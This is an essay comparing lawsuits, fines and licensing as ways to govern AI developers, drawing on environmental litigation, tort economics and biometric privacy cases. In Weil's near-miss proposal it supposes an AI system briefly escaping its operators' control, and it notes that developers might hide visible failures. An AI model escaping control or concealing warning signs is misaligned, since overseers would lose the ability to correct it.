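| | CEQA suit over an apartment building | Class action for statutory damages | Injury suit against an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff attacks | A city's approval | A company's breach of a statute | A company's product or conduct |
| Who may sue | Almost anyone | People the statute covers, sometimes without injury | The injured person or the family |
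| When | Before construction | After the breach | After the harm |
| What a win brings | Cancellation of the approval | A fixed sum per violation | Compensation for the loss |
| Whether delay alone helps the plaintiff | Yes | Only as pressure to settle | Rarely |

The public approval matters most because a judge can cancel it. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, a gas line of roughly 300 miles from West Virginia to Virginia, needed approvals from several federal agencies. Judge Karen Henderson of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, recounts its history in a 2025 concurring opinion. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the line in October 2017. Environmental groups then challenged one permit after another, and a different appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, voided or suspended approvals from four other agencies, some more than once. The line opened in June 2024,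 a year after Congress approved the remaining permits itself. Henderson writes that such groups rarely win their cases but succeed anyway because "delay is the coin of the realm". A lawyer with more than forty years of permit work in California makes a related point in City Journal, arguing that if only the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) were reformed, the same obstruction would continue under other parts of permitting law.

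SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, requires no such approval. Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model, and no agency certifies the model or the plan. There is therefore no permit for an opponent to challenge or a judge to rescind. Financing also differs, because lenders won't finance a building while a suit is pending, whereas an AI developer has already paid for training by the time it is ready to release a model.

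A private plaintiff could delay a release only if a statute allowed private injunctions and a judge granted one. Suppose a law required a developer to publish test results before release and let any resident seek an order enforcing that duty. A judge could then make the company wait, though the company could end the delay by publishing the results.

Who may sue depends partly on the court. Federal courts require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court gave the example of a woman driving home near a reckless driver who never hits her, and said she would have no grounds to sue. It went further in a 2026 order in a dispute over the White House ballroom, holding by five votes to four that an interest in looking at a historic site is not enough for a suit over damage to it. In *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (Dorf on Law, 2026),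 Michael Dorf argues that the order misreads the Court's precedents. Under that order, a general fear of AI is very unlikely to be enough for a suit in federal court.

But as Goldberg and Hansen point out, the constitutional injury requirement doesn't bind state courts. A state legislature could let uninjured residents sue, as California did under CEQA. The requirement also weakens safety enforcement, because if a developer releases a dangerous model and by luck no one is hurt, only a public enforcer can act.

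The pipeline litigation also shows how much the remedy matters. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit found that the energy commission had failed to explain why it dismissed certain concerns about soil erosion. The court left the commission's order in force and sent it back for a better explanation, so that construction could resume promptly. Opponents had won on a point of law, as they had in the Fourth Circuit, but this win gave them no right to stop work while the agency corrected its mistake.

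An injured person suing for compensation gains nothing from delay, because neither they nor a lawyer working for a share of the award gets paid until the case is resolved. The company may be the one to prolong the case, which is nearly the reverse of CEQA suits, where delay can help the plaintiff.

### A license would give opponents something to cancel

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. Developers who released a model without complying would face a penalty of $1 million a day. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill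 "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The department would hold the veto at first, but private opponents could gain one through the courts.

Opponents of an AI release wouldn't need a private right of action to sue. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people "adversely affected or aggrieved" by a federal agency's action ask a court to review it. *The Accidental Architecture of NEPA* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that NEPA has no provision for private suits, yet is the most litigated environmental statute in the country. Checking an AI bill for the words "private right of action" is therefore a poor way to tell whether opponents could use it to block a release.

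Suppose the department approved a model in March, and in April someone sued, arguing that the tests had left out one way of misusing it. If a judge agreed and voided the approval, the developer would have to withdraw the model or risk the daily fine until the department had done more testing. The department would learn to test for everything a challenger might think of, as highway agencies learned to pad their impact statements.

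The plaintiff might well be a competitor, because a rival company with sales to lose has a more concrete injury than a citizen who fears the technology. In the 1970 case that loosened the federal rules on who may sue, the plaintiffs were data-processing companies objecting to a ruling that let banks compete with them. In the 1,234 CEQA cases that Data4Democracy examined, businesses had filed twice as many as environmental groups. One business sued to stop a gas station across the street from expanding.

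The danger comes from combining a required approval with open-ended judicial review, and Congress could prevent much of it when writing the licensing law. It could limit who may challenge an approval, require challengers to file within a month, as Germany does for infrastructure, or tell judges to leave the approval in force while the department corrects an error. A license could even come with protection for developers. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball considers a compromise in which they accept a central regulator in exchange for a safe harbor from tort suits or firm limits on liability.

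### When the threat of damages is enough

The objectors' best answer is that a company can fear a judgment as much as an injunction. R Street Institute's *America’s Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* predicts that developers facing vague liability rules will withdraw products or settle weak claims to avoid long lawsuits. When one company trains a model, another adapts it, and a third offers it to the public, none of them can know in advance how a court would divide the blame, so none can price the risk.

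Suppose a developer expects to earn $300 million from a new model, and its lawyers put the chance of a $10 billion judgment between 1% and 10%. The expected cost of a judgment is then between $100 million and $1 billion. Releasing the model makes sense at the low end, but at the high end the expected cost is more than three times the expected earnings. A cautious board would hold the model back, even without a court order.

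Ball also complains of "casino dynamics" in tort cases, in which a lucky few win large sums. He notes that COVID vaccines, rocket launches, cell towers and social media all had some legal protection from liability, and that most software has escaped it in practice. These examples show that protected industries can flourish, but not that they needed the protection. Cars and household appliances spread widely while their makers faced tort suits. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, expects special penalties for AI to favor well-resourced companies over start-ups and nonprofits. This objection is weaker against a statute that covers only the largest developers.

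Unlike an injunction, the threat of damages leaves the decision with the developer, who can test the model for longer, restrict access, buy insurance, or release the model and accept the risk. If damages roughly equal the harm, the releases that a company abandons will tend to be those likely to do more harm than they earn, which are the ones liability is meant to stop. The objection is much stronger against damages unrelated to harm, such as the $50 billion for a missing disclosure, and against duties so vague that a careful company can't tell whether it has met them.

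Ball complicates the objectors' case by conceding that liability, in his view, only weakly encourages companies to guard against catastrophes, because managers tend to put such extreme costs out of their minds. Managers who ignore a remote chance of ruin won't cancel a release over it either, though frequent suits over ordinary harms would worry them more. If this is right, tort liability could slow down everyday chatbots while having little effect on the releases that AI safety bills are mainly about.

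R Street Institute also warns of an "avalanche" of litigation, while saying that arbitration clauses, strict rules on injury and obstacles to class actions will keep many AI claims out of court. Both claims can be true if most of the money is paid in settlements, though R Street offers no figures for AI. Like Goldberg and Hansen, it accepts some liability where a defective system causes a tangible injury. The remaining, narrower dispute is over suits by people without such injuries and how precisely a statute must define a developer's duties.

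### Whether judges or private plaintiffs did the damage

People who agree that environmental lawsuits went wrong disagree about the cause. Henderson thinks "the judiciary bears much of the blame". In her account, courts created the close review of impact statements, relaxed the rules on who could sue, and treated guidance from a White House council as binding law. In 1981 that council thought even large energy projects could complete an impact statement within a year, but by 2018 the average had reached four and a half years.

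Henderson then blames litigation for another 4.2 years of delay, but that figure is the Breakthrough Institute average, which overstates the delay. The other judges on the panel didn't join her opinion and ruled for the pipeline on narrower grounds.

In SSRC's *A Conservative Law of Abundance?*, Nicholas Bagley praises the opinion and hopes that both parties will "step away from a court-centered approach" to managing government agencies. He objects to the way courts supervise agencies. An injured person's suit against an AI company involves no such supervision, so one can accept everything he says there and still favor tort liability for AI.

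Data4Democracy also blames the courts, but says of the California ruling that extended CEQA to private construction, "It was the invitation to sue." In this account, the invitation is so powerful because of a set of rules that a legislature could change one at a time, including fee-shifting that works almost only in the challengers' favor.

*How Private Enforcement Exacerbates Climate Change* puts more of the blame on the plaintiffs. An agency has to weigh competing public goals, while private enforcers can pursue a single interest without anyone checking their priorities. That would be a problem even if judges were more restrained.

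The two explanations are hard to separate in the historical record, because judges could expand NEPA only in cases that private parties brought. The Supreme Court's 2025 *Seven County* decision may help separate them, since it narrowed judicial review without changing the right to sue. According to Troutman Energy Report, the D.C. Circuit rejected a challenge by the Sierra Club and another group to a gas pipeline in Tennessee in September 2025 and declared that "the era of searching NEPA review is over". Intensive review was probably the larger problem if projects now move much faster. But if opponents keep suing and investors keep waiting for the outcome, the right to sue matters more than Henderson acknowledges.

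Goldberg and Hansen want AI statutes to rule out private enforcement expressly, because courts can find a right to sue in a statute that doesn't mention one. The history of NEPA supports them on that, and also suggests that legislatures should define the duties narrowly, whoever enforces them. A judge can add little to a duty to publish the results of named tests by a certain date, but a duty to publish an "adequate" safety plan would invite the same arguments over missing topics that impact statements do.

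## What economic theory says about deterrence by fines and by lawsuits

Fines and damages deter a dangerous release only if the developer expects to pay more than it saves by being careless. Economists have worked out this comparison in detail, mostly for car accidents, pollution and defective products, and much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. They usually model a company that estimates its risks correctly and minimizes its expected costs. If Ball is right that managers avoid thinking about extreme costs, fines and damages will deter real companies less than the models predict.

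### When a precaution pays

A company that cares only about money takes a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < fall in the probability of harm × probability of being held liable × sum the company can pay

The sum it can pay is the damages or the company's total resources, whichever is smaller.

Suppose an AI system could cause $2 trillion of harm, and a safety measure costing $500 million a year would cut the yearly probability of that harm from 0.10% to 0.06%. The measure prevents $800 million in expected harm each year (0.04% of $2 trillion), so it is worth adopting. A developer that would certainly have to pay for all the harm saves $800 million a year in expected damages and adopts the measure. If the developer could pay only $1 trillion, it saves $400 million and declines. It also declines if it could pay in full but plaintiffs would succeed only 60% of the time, because it then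 saves $480 million. If both problems apply, it saves $240 million.

Liability is meant to reduce risk only as far as the added care is worth its cost. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an accident that causes a loss of 100. Its probability is 15% if the injurer takes no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with high care, which costs 6. Moderate care is best for society, because going from no care to moderate care costs 3 and prevents 5 in expected losses, while going on to high care costs another 3 and prevents only 2. An injurer who has to pay damages equal to the harm will also choose moderate care.

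If damages double to 200, high care saves the injurer a further 4 in expected payments for an extra cost of 3, so the injurer takes too much care. Care and expected damages then cost the injurer 22 in total, up from 13 when damages equaled the harm. An injurer who gains 20 from the activity will therefore give it up, even though continuing it would have left society better off by 7. The abundance movement's worry about damages fits this case, because awards well above the harm can stop a useful product without any injunction.

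### How negligence changes the sums

The $2 trillion example assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, the same developer may be more careful. If courts treat the $500 million measure as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so the measure removes the whole expected judgment. For a developer that can pay $1 trillion, this saves 0.10% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, which is more than the measure costs. If plaintiffs always succeed against a careless developer, the measure is worthwhile under negligence for a developer with at least $500 billion in assets, compared with $1.25 trillion under strict liability.

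Shavell (1986) proved a general version of this result in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. In one of his examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility can lose no more than $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on safety. A negligence rule reduces the underspending because a utility that spends enough on safety is not liable. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan later argued, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, that an injurer's insolvency and a victim's reluctance to sue affect accident prevention in different ways. They model situations in which negligence may lose this advantage and do worse than strict liability.

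Under a negligence rule, an injurer that takes reasonable care does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it may do too much of a risky activity. In Shavell's example with moderate care, the injurer spends 3 on precautions and victims bear expected losses of 10. The injurer will go ahead with an activity worth only 5 to it, although the activity costs society 13. This matters for AI because a developer that has met the courts' standard of care can train larger models, or release them to more people, without paying for the remaining risk. Under strict liability, it would have to take that risk into account.

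Courts also need much more information to apply negligence than strict liability. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, but under negligence it also has to determine the best level of care and what the injurer did. The court can't include behavior it can't observe in the standard, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. If courts sometimes misjudge care, companies may take more care than they should, to leave a margin for error. This is the economic basis for the complaint that vague duties make even careful developers overcautious.

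Legal writers have recently disagreed about how hard it would be to prove negligence in AI cases. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the complexity of AI can make the facts too unclear for an injured person to meet the burden of proof, even when it seems that someone must have made a mistake. Courts had similar trouble with manufactured goods in the mid-twentieth century and responded with strict liability for defective products, though they have since drifted back toward negligence for faulty designs and warnings. The article considers a truly strict liability rule viable for AI.

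*Operational Agency* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of proving fault, because developers leave evidence. A court could examine whether a model's safeguards were robust or "brittle", what constraints the developer chose in training, and whether people oversaw the system. The article compares developers with a tugboat operator who failed to get the means to learn of a danger. It argues that a developer that ignores warning signs is arguably in a worse position, because the signs are already in its own records.

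But a developer partly controls what records exist. Suppose the developer in the main example can pay the full $2 trillion, takes no precaution and would lose in court 60% of the time. Its expected payments are $1.2 billion a year. If it stops keeping detailed logs and its chance of losing falls to 30%, it saves $600 million a year, more than the safety measure would save it, without making anyone safer. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. A court could, for example, presume that the missing logs would have helped the plaintiff. A statute that requires companies to keep records would also reduce the gain from not having them.

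### Escaping a judgment and being unable to pay it

When companies often escape liability, legislatures or courts can raise the damages for those held liable. Under Shavell's rule, damages equal the harm divided by the probability of being held liable. If that probability is 60%, damages for $2 trillion of harm would be about $3.3 trillion. A developer able to pay that much would again save $800 million by adopting the safety measure. The increase would not affect the incentives of a developer that can pay only $1 trillion.

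Doubt about who caused the harm can let every company escape liability. Suppose criminals build a damaging computer virus with one of three companies' AI models, and each model is equally likely to be the one they used. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the harm is above 50%, so none of the three developers would pay. Shavell describes proportional liability, an alternative that courts have sometimes used, under which each developer would pay a third of the damages. This can restore the incentive to be careful if the court estimates the shares correctly.

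Limited assets also affect which precautions a company chooses. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution* finds that injurers who can't pay for all the harm they cause may favor measures that make accidents less likely over measures that make them less severe. A developer with $1 trillion in assets gains nothing in court from a measure that shrinks a $4 trillion disaster to $2 trillion, because it would lose everything either way. Releasing a model to a small group first might be a measure of this second kind, since any failure would do less damage.

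A company that could not pay for the harm from a disaster may still be able to pay a charge equal to the expected harm. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 in assets releases pollution that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm could not pay a $1 million judgment, but it could pay a $10,000 charge. In the AI example, the charge would be $2 billion a year without the safety measure and $1.2 billion with it. A developer that can pay only $1 trillion would then adopt the measure, which it declined under strict liability.

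A fine for unsafe conduct has the same advantage, since the government can collect it before any disaster. If the state would detect half of all failures to adopt the $500 million measure, a fine of just over $1 billion would make adopting it the cheaper choice. The largest developers could pay that. A cap of a few million dollars on fines would remove most of this advantage. But someone in government has to know that the measure is worth requiring, or how large the risk is. Liability for ordinary harms doesn't require that knowledge in advance.

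### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

| Factor | Favors liability | Favors regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the government | The government knows more than the company |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for the harm it might cause | The harm could exceed what the company can pay |
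| Chance of escaping suit | Victims can easily identify who harmed them and sue | Harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Accidents, and therefore suits, are rare | Checking compliance costs less than litigation |

Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control for the typical tort, and that regulation should directly constrain major hazards to health and the environment.

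For an everyday injury, such as a chatbot giving one user dangerous medical advice, most of the factors favor liability. The developer can pay, and the victim knows which product was involved, though proving that the advice caused the injury may still be hard. For a catastrophe, the factors conflict. The harm could exceed any company's assets, which favors regulation, but the developer probably knows more than the government about what its model can do, which favors liability. A duty to report test results and serious incidents, as in SB 53, is meant to narrow this difference in knowledge, and it could do so even if the state never approved or rejected a model.

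In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell finds that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. Regulation alone isn't enough because regulators don't know enough about each company's risks, and liability alone isn't enough because companies that might escape suit or be unable to pay have too little reason to be careful. When both are used, regulation can set a minimum level of safety, and liability can encourage companies to go further where they know of a cheap precaution.

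A model by the economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer gives more support for protecting developers from lawsuits. In the model, both courts and regulators make mistakes about whether a company should have taken a precaution. Suppose a new product would earn its developer $50 million and give users benefits worth another $500 million. If a careful developer still faced a 10% chance of a mistaken $1 billion judgment, it would expect to lose $100 million in court and would drop the product. Replacing lawsuits with rules could make the release worthwhile again.

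Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that barring suits in this way may be efficient when an activity's benefits to society exceed the harm that too few precautions could cause. An ordinary chatbot could plausibly meet that condition. The condition is much harder to meet for a system with expected harm of $2 billion a year, particularly if the regulator's staff can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

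### Why private parties sue too much or too little

In *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974), William Landes and Richard Posner of the University of Chicago examined who should bring cases. They were responding to a proposal by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler to let private firms catch offenders and keep the fines. Landes and Posner showed that such firms would tend to enforce the law too much.

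Suppose an offense does $1,000 of harm and catching offenders is expensive. The state can save money by catching only one in ten and fining each of them $10,000. Offenders then expect to pay $1,000, which equals the harm. But the high fine gives a private enforcer who keeps it a reason to spend more on catching offenders. If private enforcers raise the chance of being caught to four in ten, offenders expect to pay $4,000, four times the harm. A public agency can keep the fine high and its own effort low because it doesn't have to pursue every profitable case.

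Large statutory damages for trivial breaches can have this effect. A legislature might set them high because it expects few people to sue, but the large sum might then attract many suits. To avoid this, it could lower the sum per violation when it allows more people to sue.

Private parties can also sue too little. Suppose a company could spend $1,000 to remove a 10% chance of harming someone by $20,000. The precaution is worth $2,000 to society, but if a lawsuit costs the victim $30,000, no victim will sue and the company won't spend the $1,000. If the company expected victims to sue, it would take the precaution, and no one would have to go to court. But a victim deciding whether to sue has no reason to consider this benefit to other people.

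Victims also don't count the defendant's legal costs, which can lead them to sue too often. Someone with a $100,000 loss may spend $30,000 on a lawyer and force the company to spend as much. If the company couldn't have prevented the accident cheaply, the two sides have spent $60,000 just to move money from one to the other. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell therefore concludes that the government may need to either discourage or encourage suits. Awarding legal fees to winning plaintiffs helps when valid claims are too small to pursue, but it makes the problem worse where people already sue too often.

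Landes and Posner compare private enforcers with a public agency that chooses the best possible level of enforcement. Real attorneys general can fall well short of this ideal. Their lawyers have other laws to enforce, and their offices may lack engineers who can judge whether a developer's tests were adequate. An elected attorney general might go easy on a major local employer, or sue an unpopular company for publicity. An attorney general can decline to bring a profitable case, which protects companies from overenforcement, but can use the same discretion to ignore a serious violation.

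Private suits are most useful when private people know things the state doesn't, which is why Fukuyama accepts them in employment law. A parent whose child was harmed after months of conversations with a chatbot may have the messages. But if a developer skips a pre-release test for dangerous capabilities, neither the attorney general nor the public will know unless an employee speaks up or the law requires disclosure. Letting every resident sue would add many plaintiffs but hardly any information. An AI statute could therefore let only the attorney general enforce paperwork requirements, while injured users keep their right to sue for harm.

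### Weil's proposal for near misses

Ordinary damages can't deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes in which compensation wouldn't be feasible. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he therefore proposes that courts charge developers for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident shows that they were taking it.

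*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post explaining the paper, identifies two gaps in American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages (sums beyond the victim's loss) only in narrow circumstances. It proposes applying strict liability and making punitive damages available more often.

Courts already apply strict liability to activities the law treats as "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and pose large risks even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for Noema, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and he sees the development of frontier AI in much the same way. The requirement that the activity be uncommon could make strict liability harder to apply to AI, since hundreds of millions of people use it, although only a few companies train the most capable models.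 *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that courts should drop the requirement because it exempts common activities, such as hunting and construction, however dangerous they are.

In the example of a $2 trillion disaster with a yearly probability of 0.10%, the expected harm is $2 billion a year. Suppose the same system has a 5% chance each year of a near miss, in which it escapes its operators' control for a day and does $10 million of damage. If a court added $40 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, the developer would expect to pay 5% of $40 billion, or $2 billion a year, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. A company with $1 trillion could pay that award, but it could not pay $2 trillion after the disaster itself.

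The award should also depend on how closely the two risks are connected. Suppose the $500 million safety measure cuts both by 40%. The chance of a near miss falls from 5% to 3%, which saves the developer $800 million in expected punitive damages, exactly the measure's value to society. If the measure cut near misses by 40% but disasters by only 20%, it would prevent just $400 million of expected harm, and the right award would be $20 billion. As a formula:

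punitive damages = (expected harm from the disaster ÷ probability of the near miss) × (percentage fall in disaster risk ÷ percentage fall in near-miss risk)

The last term is an elasticity, and Weil wants courts to give it heavy weight, partly to answer the objection that developers would suppress the warning signs. A company might train its model not to cause small, visible accidents while leaving the underlying danger in place. If preventing a type of accident does nothing to prevent a disaster, the elasticity is zero and the developer owes no punitive damages for that accident. Weil concedes that such suppression is a real problem. A court would still have to estimate the elasticity for a disaster that has never happened, perhaps from the testimony of experts whom the developer pays.

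The probability of disaster is even harder to estimate. If the two sides' experts put it at 0.01% and 1% a year, the award in the example could be anywhere from $4 billion to $400 billion. Near misses must also be much more common than disasters, or the developer will again be unable to pay. If both had a 0.10% chance each year, the award would have to be $2 trillion. And if a disaster came without a near miss, there would be no earlier case in which to charge the developer for it.

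Unpredictable awards can still give companies the right incentive if they are correct on average. Shavell shows that damages equal to the average harm work as well as damages that match the harm in each accident, at least for a company indifferent to risk. But a cautious board fears a small chance of an enormous award more than a certain payment with the same expected value. The company may also face only one such verdict in its lifetime, so errors would not average out over many cases.

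Jurors also add some uncertainty. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) tests whether mock jurors dividing the blame for harm involving generative AI adjust the percentages to get the outcome they prefer. A small change can decide who pays. In some states, a victim who is 50% at fault for a $1 million loss collects $500,000, while one who is 51% at fault collects nothing. The paper cites an earlier comparison by Best and Donohue, who found that juries in states with this rule were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% than juries in states without a cutoff. States differ in other ways too, so the rule may not be the whole explanation. The paper also cites research by Hans that found no support for the simple idea that juries make corporations pay because they are rich.

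Weil says that most objections come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that legislatures would adopt his plan, and that few dispute its merits if the risk is real. The difficulty of estimating probabilities is a different kind of objection, because someone can be convinced that the danger is real and still have no idea whether its probability is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. A regulator deciding how much testing to require faces much the same uncertainty, but it can hire specialists and revise its rules as evidence arrives, whereas a jury sets an award only once. Weil has also written about how technical safety researchers could help courts apply the damages, in a second post that Ammann shared on the AI Alignment Forum.

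Scholars disagree about how much of AI policy should rest on lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government sets up meaningful regulation. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the core problem that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. Shavell's models support Weil's position for harms that a company can pay for. For catastrophes, his case depends on whether courts can set punitive damages roughly right and whether legislatures will allow awards thousands of times larger than the victim's loss.

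Such an award would also give whoever brought the case an enormous sum, which by Landes and Posner's reasoning would draw lawyers into searching for anything they could call a near miss. Punitive damages can deter the developer no matter who receives them, so the state could collect most of the money and leave the victim with compensation and enough extra to make suing worthwhile.

Weil has since put more emphasis on ensuring that someone can pay. Harvard College (2026) announced that he would give a talk in February 2026 on a framework that combines strict liability with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Punitive damages would address uninsurable risks.

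## What happened under biometric privacy and labor laws

Illinois and Texas have similar laws on fingerprint and face data, but in Illinois anyone whose rights a company violates can sue it for a fixed sum, while in Texas only the attorney general can sue. The states differ in other ways, but comparing them is the closest thing to a real test of Landes and Posner's prediction that large fixed sums attract too many private suits. California has a third design, in which workers sue for penalties on the state's behalf.

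### The same Facebook feature in two states

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before collecting this data, a company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. People whose rights are violated can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if those are higher. Winning plaintiffs can also get legal fees and an injunction. The Texas law, CUBI, also requires notice and consent, though neither has to be in writing, and lets the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation.

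In 2011 Facebook, now Meta, introduced a feature that scanned the faces in users' photos and suggested whom to tag. Illinois users brought a class action, and Meta agreed in 2020 to settle it for $650 million, according to the law firm Hunton. Texas sued over the same feature in February 2022 and settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. The Texas Attorney General called it the largest settlement any single state had ever obtained. The settlements come to about $50 per resident in Illinois and $45 in Texas. The Illinois money went to users and their lawyers, while Meta is paying the Texas money to the state government.

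The year before Texas sued, Meta had already announced that it would stop using facial recognition and erase the face records of more than a billion people, according to an Associated Press report cited by Townhall. The private lawsuit in Illinois is therefore more likely than the Texas suit to have helped end the feature, though Meta may have had other reasons to drop it. The Illinois suit may also have influenced the Texas settlement, since Texas's lawyers knew how much Meta had already paid in Illinois.

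The suit against Meta was Texas's first under CUBI. JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas for allegedly violating biometric privacy* (2024) dates the statute to 2001 and Hunton dates it to 2009, so the suit came either 21 or 13 years later. Private enforcement also started slowly. According to Legal Dive, the first class action under BIPA came in 2015, seven years after the law passed.

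Texas also hired two private law firms, Keller Postman and McKool Smith, to work on the case. So private lawyers helped bring the suits in both states, but in Texas an elected official decided whether to sue. Consumer Reports praised the Texas case and called it an outlier, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. Meta maintained that it had complied with the law and that Texas was overreaching by seeking an injunction, according to Biometric Update's *Meta’s $1.4B settlement in Texas biometric data privacy lawsuit approved*. Leaving enforcement to an attorney general does not by itself rule out orders to stop using a product.

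In 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about face and voice data, location tracking and private browsing. It is unclear how much of the money was for the face and voice data. In Illinois, Google paid $100 million over its photo services, according to Techlicious' *Apple faces a $32.5 billion lawsuit over Photos face scans*.

| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | People whose rights a company violated | The attorney general |
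| Sum per violation | $1,000 or $5,000 | Up to $25,000 |
| First major action | 2015, after 7 years | 2022, after 13 or 21 years |
| Number of suits | More than 2,000 since 2018 | First suit in 2022 |
| Recovery from Meta | $650 million | $1.4 billion |
| Recovery from Google | $100 million | $1.375 billion, including other privacy claims |
| Typical defendants | Employers, their suppliers and consumer apps | The largest technology companies |

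### Time clocks and sandwich shops

The Institute for Legal Reform (2024), a business lobby, counts only 15 class actions under BIPA from 2008 through 2016. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, in which a mother sued because an amusement park had taken her 14-year-old son's fingerprint for a season pass. The park argued that the boy had suffered no actual harm, but the court held that a violation of his rights under the statute was enough to sue.

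*The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann et al., 2025) covers 909 cases filed in federal court between January 2015 and September 2024. Yearly filings rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020. Most of that growth followed *Rosenbach*, although companies were also adopting the technology more widely. The total across federal and state courts reached 427 class actions in 2024, according to figures from the defense firm Duane Morris published by Legal Newsline (2026).

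Most defendants were not technology giants. In Fensom and colleagues' sample, workers brought 58% of cases, typically after scanning a finger to clock in. Manufacturing and retail accounted for 44% of all cases. Bloomberg Law's *Most Illinois Biometric Privacy Suits Hit Employers, Study Finds* (2023) reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, traced 88% of 677 filings to workplace timekeeping disputes. More than half of the filings the group counted came from state courts, which Fensom and colleagues left out, so the 58% and 88% figures may not conflict.

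The sandwich chain Pret A Manger paid $677,000 in a case covering about 800 workers, according to the National Law Review. That is roughly $850 per worker before any legal fees. An attorney general is unlikely to spend two years on a case about one employer's time clocks, so private suits probably reach violations that public enforcement would miss.

It is harder to say whether those violations were worth pursuing. Business groups told the Illinois Supreme Court that no plaintiff in the more than 1,700 suits filed since 2019 had alleged a data breach or identity theft. The lack of such allegations doesn't make the suits pointless, because the law is meant to give people a choice before anything goes wrong, and nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint. But the damages were not based on any measured loss.

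### How a filing deadline became a $17 billion claim

Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant in Illinois. The chain made employees scan their fingerprints to open their pay stubs and work computers, and a supplier checked each scan. Cothron alleged that White Castle did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after BIPA took effect.

White Castle replied that the violation happened only once, with Cothron's first scan after the law took effect in 2008, so she had sued too late. Cothron answered that every scan was a new violation, so she could still sue over the recent ones. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), four of the seven Illinois Supreme Court justices agreed with her. They reasoned that the system had to capture her fingerprint each time to compare it with the stored copy.

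This saved her case but also multiplied the possible damages, because the statute sets an amount for "each violation". White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former employees, or about $1.8 million each. At $1,000 per employee, the total would have been $9.5 million.

The dissenting justices pointed out that workers would now gain by waiting to sue while the scans added up. They also said that an employer that intentionally sells a worker's fingerprint to a stranger owes $5,000, while one that uses the fingerprint to let the worker log in to a computer could owe hundreds or thousands of times as much.

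The majority thought the statute's wording left it no choice. It also thought that without penalties for repeated scans, a company that had already broken the law would have little incentive to start complying. The dissent answered that such a company could still face an injunction and would owe damages to every new employee. The majority also noted that the law says a winning plaintiff "may" recover damages, which lets a trial judge award less, and that nothing in the law suggested an intent to destroy businesses. It asked the legislature to clarify its intent.

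Filings of biometric privacy suits in Illinois state courts rose from 74 in the two months before the decision to 122 in the two months after, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Cases Jump 65% After Seminal Ruling* (2023). In the Chicago-area court that receives most of these suits, filings of all kinds rose by only 2.8%, so a general increase in litigation can't explain the jump.

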